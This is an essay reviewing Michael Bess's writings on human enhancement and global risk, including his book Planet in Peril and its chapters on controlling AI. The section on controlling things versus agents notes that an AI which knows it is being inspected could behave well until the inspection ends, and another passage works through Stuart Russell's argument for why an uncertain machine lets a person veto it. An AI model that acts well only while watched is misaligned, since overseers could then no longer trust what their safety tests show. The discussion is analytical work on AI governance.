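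The phase-out of CFCs is a poor model for enhancement in most other ways. Only a limited number of companies made CFCs, and their customers didn't care which gas kept their food cold, so the manufacturers could switch to substitutes. There is no obvious substitute to offer someone who wants a better memory. Ozone loss would also have hurt every country, including those that released the chemicals, whereas the first country to enhance its people would expect an advantage.

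J. B. Ruhl, a Vanderbilt law professor and a friend of Bess, raises this problem in a very favorable review, *A Legal Futurism Treasure Chest* (Ruhl, 2016). He asks what would stop North Korea if the United States held back on moral grounds. Armies have obvious reasons to be interested in enhancement. *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* (Evans, Gross and Shandler, 2025) discusses long-standing worries about "super soldiers" and gives modafinil, a drug that helps pilots stay awake, as an example.

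Enforcement would be harder too, because the same pill can be treatment for one person and enhancement for another, whereas an inspector can identify a CFC in a laboratory. Whether anyone can draw a clear line between treatment and enhancement is a "particularly thorny question", according to a literature review quoted in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*.

Competitive sport seems a closer precedent, and it isn't encouraging. Bess himself describes an arms race between regulators and the makers of illicit drugs, "with no end in sight". Athletes put up with blood tests and bans that few other people would accept, and many still cheat.

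The Montreal model works best for embryo editing, because editing embryos requires fertility clinics and rare skills, relatively few parents need it to avoid passing on a disease, and dozens of countries already forbid it. A treaty limited to embryo editing looks feasible, but one that covered pills would probably need the draconian surveillance Bess warned about in 2008.

### Reviews, and the forecasts ten years on

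Kirkus Reviews praised *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* as an "insightful philosophical analysis of how we must adjust". The reviewer called the opening chapters on technology cheerful and the rest more thoughtful, and quoted Bess's warning that people who give themselves over to artifice may lose touch with the planet, their own bodies and their families.

Brian Clegg's review for Popular Science Books, *Make Way for the Super Humans* (2016), was more critical. He loved the fictional scenes, which he had expected to hate, but found the opening section stiff. He objected mainly to the forecasting. Bess studies why some past predictions came true, but Clegg thought the forecasters were mostly lucky and compared this to asking why some people choose winning lottery numbers. He was fairly confident that much of what Bess describes would never happen.

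Moody admired the book but doubted that its scenarios were vivid enough to change anything, and expected humanity to muddle through as usual. Clegg's criticism weakens the case for acting now more than it weakens the ethical chapters. The case for acting now depends on the technology being fairly close, while a thought experiment about shared memories can be useful even if nobody ever shares one.

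In 2016 Bess put major genetic interventions "perhaps 20 years away or more", but some of this was closer than he thought. Two years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had targeted a single gene, with messy results, which was a far smaller change than the redesign Bess had in mind. Still, most scientists had not wanted anyone to bring edited embryos to term, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

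Embryo editing has remained off limits since then, but that may soon change. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study it, while several scientific and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium. Some American companies already let parents choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence, sometimes for tens of thousands of dollars. The predictions are weak, but the price fits Bess's worry about haves and have-nots.

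Bess also reported Berger's guess that human trials of the memory implant could begin around 2025, but they began sooner. In 2018 a team that included Berger described tests on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The patients' scores on memory tasks rose by roughly 35 percent. Other implants have moved more slowly from the laboratory to ordinary life. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first device in a human in January 2024 and had about twenty trial participants by early 2026. Most were paralyzed people who used the device to control a computer, much as Johnny Ray had done in the 1990s with far cruder equipment.

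The medical research has roughly kept to the schedule Bess gave, and in places has moved faster. But healthy customers who want implants or edited genes haven't appeared, and his predictions about society depend on them. He allowed ten to twenty years for the big advances in bioelectronics, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

### What separates people from animals and machines

In 2018 Bess and Diana Walsh Pasulka, a scholar of religion, published *Posthumanism: The Future of Homo Sapiens*. The handbook collects scholarly essays on enhancement and its social and ethical implications.

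Bess told Kuryla he had a practical reason for writing *What Makes Us Human?*, which is still unfinished. He expected arguments over enhancement to become as bitter as those over abortion, and thought people should prepare by working out which parts of the human constitution are worth altering and which are worth keeping.

Bess plans to build the book on emergence, the way complex things arise from the interaction of simple parts. A brain can think, for instance, even though none of its neurons can. He will use this idea to explain human biology and society, then cover what people have in common with animals and machines before turning to the seven qualities he considers distinctively human. These include an inner life divided against itself and "intimations of transcendence".

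Emergence may make the last step harder. If a self can arise from cells that have none, it isn't obvious why one couldn't also arise from computer chips, so Bess will need a further argument to exclude machines. He did not rule such machines out in *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*. Bess notes that one of its appendices explains why we should defer creating autonomous, human-level AI, which suggests he thought it was possible.

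## AI and three other global dangers

Bess gave AI an appendix and part of a chapter in *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* (2015), but by *Planet in Peril* (2022) it had become one of his main subjects. In the later book, he names AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as the four greatest dangers humanity will face before 2100, and asks how countries could manage them together.

The book's *Introduction* (Bess, 2022) begins with the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945. The evening before, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Their calculations three years earlier had ruled this out. But when James Conant, one of the project's overseers, saw a much bigger flash than he had expected, he briefly thought it had happened. Bess thinks humanity is making similar bets with fossil fuels, nuclear technology,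 synthetic biology (the design of new microorganisms) and AI. He leaves out asteroids and supervolcanoes because people can do little about them.

### Runaway growth and levels of harm

According to Bess, the four technologies share a potential for uncontrolled exponential growth, in which each round of growth feeds a larger one. The 1918 influenza virus multiplied this way and killed 50 million people. By contrast, a thermostat runs by itself but doesn't multiply, and bacteria in a dish multiply only until they finish the food someone gave them.

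In a nuclear explosion, one splitting atom can cause two more to split, then four, then eight. After about a millionth of a second and eighty doublings, the number exceeds a trillion trillion. An engineered microbe could copy itself in a similar way. Fossil fuels powered machines that made it easier to extract more fuel, and world energy use grew as much between 2000 and 2010 as it had between 1910 and 1960. For AI, Bess imagines a machine that repeatedly rewrites its own software, getting better at rewriting it each time, until its designers no longer recognize it.

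The comparison works well for microbes and perhaps for AI, but less well for the other two. A chain reaction explains why a bomb is so powerful, but it ends when the bomb blows itself apart. A nuclear war would start because someone ordered a launch or misread a warning. The weapons don't multiply by themselves either, and their number fell from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 13,000 when Bess was writing.

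Bess distinguishes five levels of harm:

1. Local disaster, the destruction of a city and its surroundings.
2. Cataclysm, the destruction of large parts of a continent.
3. A return to the Stone Age, with human life severely degraded everywhere.
4. Human extinction.
5. Ecocide, the end of all life on the planet.

Bess thinks AI and synthetic biology could probably cause harm up to the fourth level, while nuclear war or severe climate change could go further. The claim about nuclear war and climate change seems exaggerated. He describes a planet that most species couldn't live on for a long time, which is terrible but isn't the end of all life. He himself mentions that an asteroid killed about 75 percent of plants and animals 66 million years ago, and life recovered.

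Bess doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and says nobody can do so precisely. He imagines a business deal that pays a million dollars if it succeeds and gets your whole family killed if it fails. You might accept if the chance of failure were one in a trillion, but hardly anyone would at one in twenty. He argues that if the chance of disaster from these technologies is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a trillion, ordinary caution isn't enough.

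### Why countries race and airliners don't

Bess's better reason for treating the four dangers together is that each government fears a rival will get a powerful technology first, so the careful ones feel they can't wait. He blames this rivalry for the failure of most attempts at control. *The International Dimension* (Bess, 2022), his chapter on the problem, discusses the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention, which illustrates his point well, banned germ weapons but set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous germ weapons program after signing it.

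His other example, President Reagan's 1983 proposal for a shield against nuclear missiles, is weaker. Bess considers it a brilliant technical idea that failed because the superpowers were still rivals. Many physicists doubted that the shield could work at all, which seems at least as good an explanation for its failure.

Kurzweil more or less accepts that competition is too strong for anyone to stop a technology once it is possible, and wants people to keep inventing defenses faster than new dangers appear. Bess replies with the history of airplanes. In 1903 Orville Wright flew 120 feet at 6.8 miles per hour. About forty years later a German jet fighter could exceed 540. Some science fiction writers of the 1950s extrapolated from this trend and predicted that by 2000 hypersonic planes would carry passengers between continents as casually as a city bus.

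Engineers built supersonic airliners, including the Concorde, but airlines couldn't run them at a reasonable cost and the public objected to the noise and pollution. Manufacturers turned to large, efficient planes with cheap seats, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Bess concludes that a technology can be feasible and exciting without being inevitable, because buyers, voters and companies influence what gets built.

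This is a good answer to anyone who assumes a trend will continue, but it is less reassuring about AI. Although passengers gave up speed when it cost too much, governments that feared each other went on buying supersonic fighters, as we would expect from Bess's own argument about competition. Airlines also lost money on faster planes, whereas AI companies expect to make money from more capable models.

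### A United Nations for 2150

Bess's solution is global governance, meaning rules and institutions through which states jointly manage problems none can solve alone. He wants to turn the United Nations into a federal system over more than a century. National governments would still do most of the governing, while the UN would take over only global matters such as military security, climate change and dangerous technologies.

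Bess would enlarge the UN Security Council and abolish the veto of its five permanent members. Votes in the UN would reflect population and economic power, whereas in the General Assembly today Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. The system would also need new checks on its own power, and enough military force and economic leverage to deal with states that cheat. He expects some of these changes by 2100 and a mature system by 2150, a date he admits is speculative.

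Abolishing the veto would be difficult because the UN Charter can't be amended without the consent of all five permanent members, so each would have to agree to give up its own. Bess hopes that attitudes will change as crises accumulate. He compares small reforms to compound interest and takes his main evidence from European unification and the green movement.

In 1950 the countries of Western Europe had just finished the latest of many wars. By 1992, when they signed the Maastricht Treaty creating the European Union, a war between them was about as likely as one between the United States and Canada. Environmentalists achieved a great deal without ever persuading everyone. Bess says that their ideas have affected almost every part of a modern economy, and that the economy would be much less green if environmentalists had given up.

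His own history of France suggests a limit to the second example. The light-green society adopted environmental measures almost everywhere but kept consuming more. Partial success helps with pollution, because every ton that a factory doesn't emit reduces the harm a little, but it might not be enough with AI if a single badly controlled system could do the damage.

The European example has limits too, as Bess acknowledges in one of his chapter titles. The founding members were neighboring democracies under American military protection, while a world federation would have to include dictatorships. Bess also points to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union gradually worked out rules for dealing with each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they even let inspectors into each other's military sites. This is better evidence than the European example,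 because the two governments deeply distrusted each other. But such gains last only if states keep to their agreements. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and Britain left the European Union in 2020.

Bess knows that the plan might fail. One chapter of *Planet in Peril* describes a world that reaches 2100 through "ruthless competition, fingers crossed", with institutions too weak to manage any of the four dangers well.

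### Controlling things and controlling agents

Bess thinks AI will be harder to control than earlier inventions because people have always been much better at managing objects and animals than at managing each other. Other people talk back, deceive us and change their minds. In *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents* (Bess, 2022), he puts the narrow AI of the time among the things people can control easily. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do a broad range of mental tasks about as well as a human, would be an agent.

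The distinction matters for safety testing because an agent that knows it is being inspected, unlike a faulty brake, can behave well until the inspection is over.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bess, 2022), an earlier chapter, lists seven likely trends. Bess expects machines to become more versatile, improve their own software and hardware, and join networks that multiply their powers. He expects the line between AI and robots to blur, and people to give the machines complicated practical jobs that require common sense about social life. He also expects that the machines will have to be able to refuse some commands, and that companies and countries will race to build them with safety as a secondary concern. Most of this was easy to recognize by late 2026, though robots had progressed much less than software.

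For a technical solution, Bess turns to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who proposes what he calls "humble AI". Russell would give a machine only the goal of satisfying human preferences, instead of a specific goal such as winning a game or raising profits. The machine would never be completely certain what those preferences were.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason of its own to let a person stop it. Suppose it estimates an 80 percent chance that its owner would like an action, which would be worth 10 points, and a 20 percent chance that the owner would hate it, which would mean a loss of 30 points. If the machine simply acts, it can expect 8 minus 6, or 2 points. If it asks first and the owner can veto the action, it can expect 8 points, because the owner would prevent the loss.

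The machine's reason to ask before acting gets weaker as it learns. If it becomes 99.9 percent sure, asking is worth only 0.03 points more than acting, and a slight delay could outweigh that. The example also assumes that the owner knows what they want and understands what the machine is about to do. It includes only one owner, while real people's preferences conflict. Bess thinks a machine must be able to refuse a terrorist's command, which would require some way to decide whose wishes count.

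Bess finds Russell persuasive and wants much more research on safety. But he doesn't think a good design would be enough, because a company afraid of losing the race has a reason to skip it. He says it will be nearly impossible to keep AI in line with human values unless the competition itself changes. It also isn't obvious how to build Russell's kind of uncertainty into the leading systems of 2026, a practical problem Bess could hardly have foreseen. These systems are language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then on judgments of good and bad answers.

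### The timetable, four years later

Bess has worried about the speed of technology for years. In a 2018 podcast that Caveat Magister summarized in *Human Nature Is a Symphony, Technology Is Changing the Instruments*, he compared the newest technologies to a car without a brake. But in 2022 he thought there was still plenty of time to deal with AI. He wrote that it posed no existential danger yet, and that for a decade or two its worst effect would probably be taking people's jobs. He placed the hard control problem three to five decades away, or between about 2052 and 2072.

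This was a normal view at the time. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers on the whole gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2059. *Planet in Peril* came out in October of that year, a few weeks before ChatGPT.

The dates look much too late now. By late 2026 AI could do much of the work of a skilled programmer, and staff at AI companies were using their models to help build better ones. This is a partial version of the loop that Bess imagined, in which a robot rebuilds itself.

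Some forecasters expect AI to do much more AI research soon. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most of this research within about two years.

This is only a scenario, and its dates may well be too early. But even if they are twenty years too early, machines that can do such research would still arrive before Bess's earliest date.

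If advanced AI arrives anywhere near 2027, a UN that matures in 2150 will be more than a century too late for the problem Bess considers hardest. Even his program for 2100 would not help. The plan would still make sense for nuclear weapons and the climate, which will remain problems as long as there are people to manage them.

Bess had already offered a partial answer, arguing that the benefits of cooperation grow by degrees. Even small agreements make the world somewhat safer immediately and allow time for larger ones. His examples include pacts among a few countries to cut emissions quickly, treaties against destabilizing weapons, better preparation for pandemics and government oversight of synthetic biology. For AI, he suggests promoting safety research.

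That list is short for AI, and it would need to be much longer if the control problem is a few years away. But the approach can work quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline three years after Szilard urged Khrushchev to create one. An agreement between the few countries that lead in AI seems a more useful model now than a world federation.

Limits on advanced AI might also be easier to enforce than Bess assumed. He expected advanced AI to be easier to build and hide than nuclear weapons, because many laboratories would be able to make it. So far, training the strongest models has required huge data centers full of specialized chips, which inspectors could find. He is right about finished models, though, since anyone can copy one if its developer releases it or a thief steals it.

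Bess doesn't seem to have published a revised forecast. He has continued to talk about AI in public, including on the Nashville television program OpenLine, but NewsChannel 5's notice, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives only his general subject, AI's implications for society. In July 2023, Vanderbilt University (2023) announced that he had appeared on Emma Chamberlain's podcast to discuss what history can teach.

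### Automation and a global minimum income

Bess has warned about job losses for longer than about losing control of AI. In his 2016 interview with Kuryla, he argued that competition and the search for profit would make automation irresistible to most businesses. Poets, priests and entrepreneurs would keep their work, but most other people would find it harder and harder to get a decent job. He expected billions of people to be unemployed within fifty years if nobody intervened. He thought societies would need a "post-capitalist" way to share the wealth that machines produced, and would also have to find people something worthwhile to do.

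By 2022 he was a little calmer, at least about the near future. He thought AI would threaten the jobs of truck drivers, accountants, data analysts and office workers over the next decade or two, but that retraining and government support could probably keep the disruption manageable.

Bess expected mass job losses first and dangerously capable machines much later. They may come in the opposite order. By late 2026 AI could do a great deal of expert work, but it had caused far less unemployment than he feared. Businesses take time to reorganize, and a machine that can do most of a job doesn't necessarily replace the person who has it.

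Bess also raised a subtler worry in the 2018 podcast, that people who spend their days with robots, which have a limited range of responses, may become more robotic themselves. This describes the effect of telephone menus well, but it fits modern chatbots less well. With chatbots, the worry might be that people will prefer them to each other.

His planned book *Overflowing Goodness* would extend the argument about jobs to the whole world. The subtitle promises to improve the lives of two billion people "without harming anyone else". Bess calls poverty a "wicked problem", with visible symptoms but tangled causes, and doesn't assume that a guaranteed income would solve it alone. He plans to ask why donors should choose a guaranteed income over other kinds of aid, how it would work in practice, what harm it might do, what obstacles it faces and whether it is morally justified. His reading includes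 Peter Singer and Jeffrey Sachs, who argue for giving much more, and William Easterly, a critic of ambitious aid plans.

Paying two billion people even one dollar a day would cost $730 billion a year, more than three times what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. That could be possible for the world economy, especially if AI makes it much richer. But taxpayers in rich countries would have to send the money abroad while automation threatened their own jobs, so it would be hard to do this without harming anyone.

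### Reviews of *Planet in Peril*

The book seems to have drawn fewer reviews than *Choices Under Fire*. In *Scared Yet?*, a review for the Tennessee literary site Chapter 16, Michael Ray Taylor found it engrossing and often horrifying, and compared its details to those of a good dystopian novel. He particularly liked the eleven fictional scenes. In one, set in 2029, two high school students who want to get into Stanford build a virus in a garage. An earthquake releases the virus, which kills half the world. Bess later retells the story with eight safeguards that prevent the disaster.

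The second version is set in 2054, after three decades of work on international rules. So in Bess's fiction, the students could build the virus 25 years before the safeguards that stop them are ready, the same timing problem he now faces with AI.

Taylor notes that nearly all the solutions would take decades of worldwide effort and that Bess includes a chapter on what could go wrong. Bess says he finished the book more optimistic than when he began, but Taylor doubts that it will reassure readers.

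The endorsements on Cambridge University Press's page for *Planet in Peril* are warmer. The environmental historian Donald Worster calls the book "sane, balanced, and deeply informed". Michael Vandenbergh, a colleague of Bess's at Vanderbilt, praises its "insightful, viable solutions". Thomas G. Weiss, a political scientist who has written extensively on the UN, is more careful. He adds "Let's hope he's right" after calling the proposed steps concrete and "hopefully doable".
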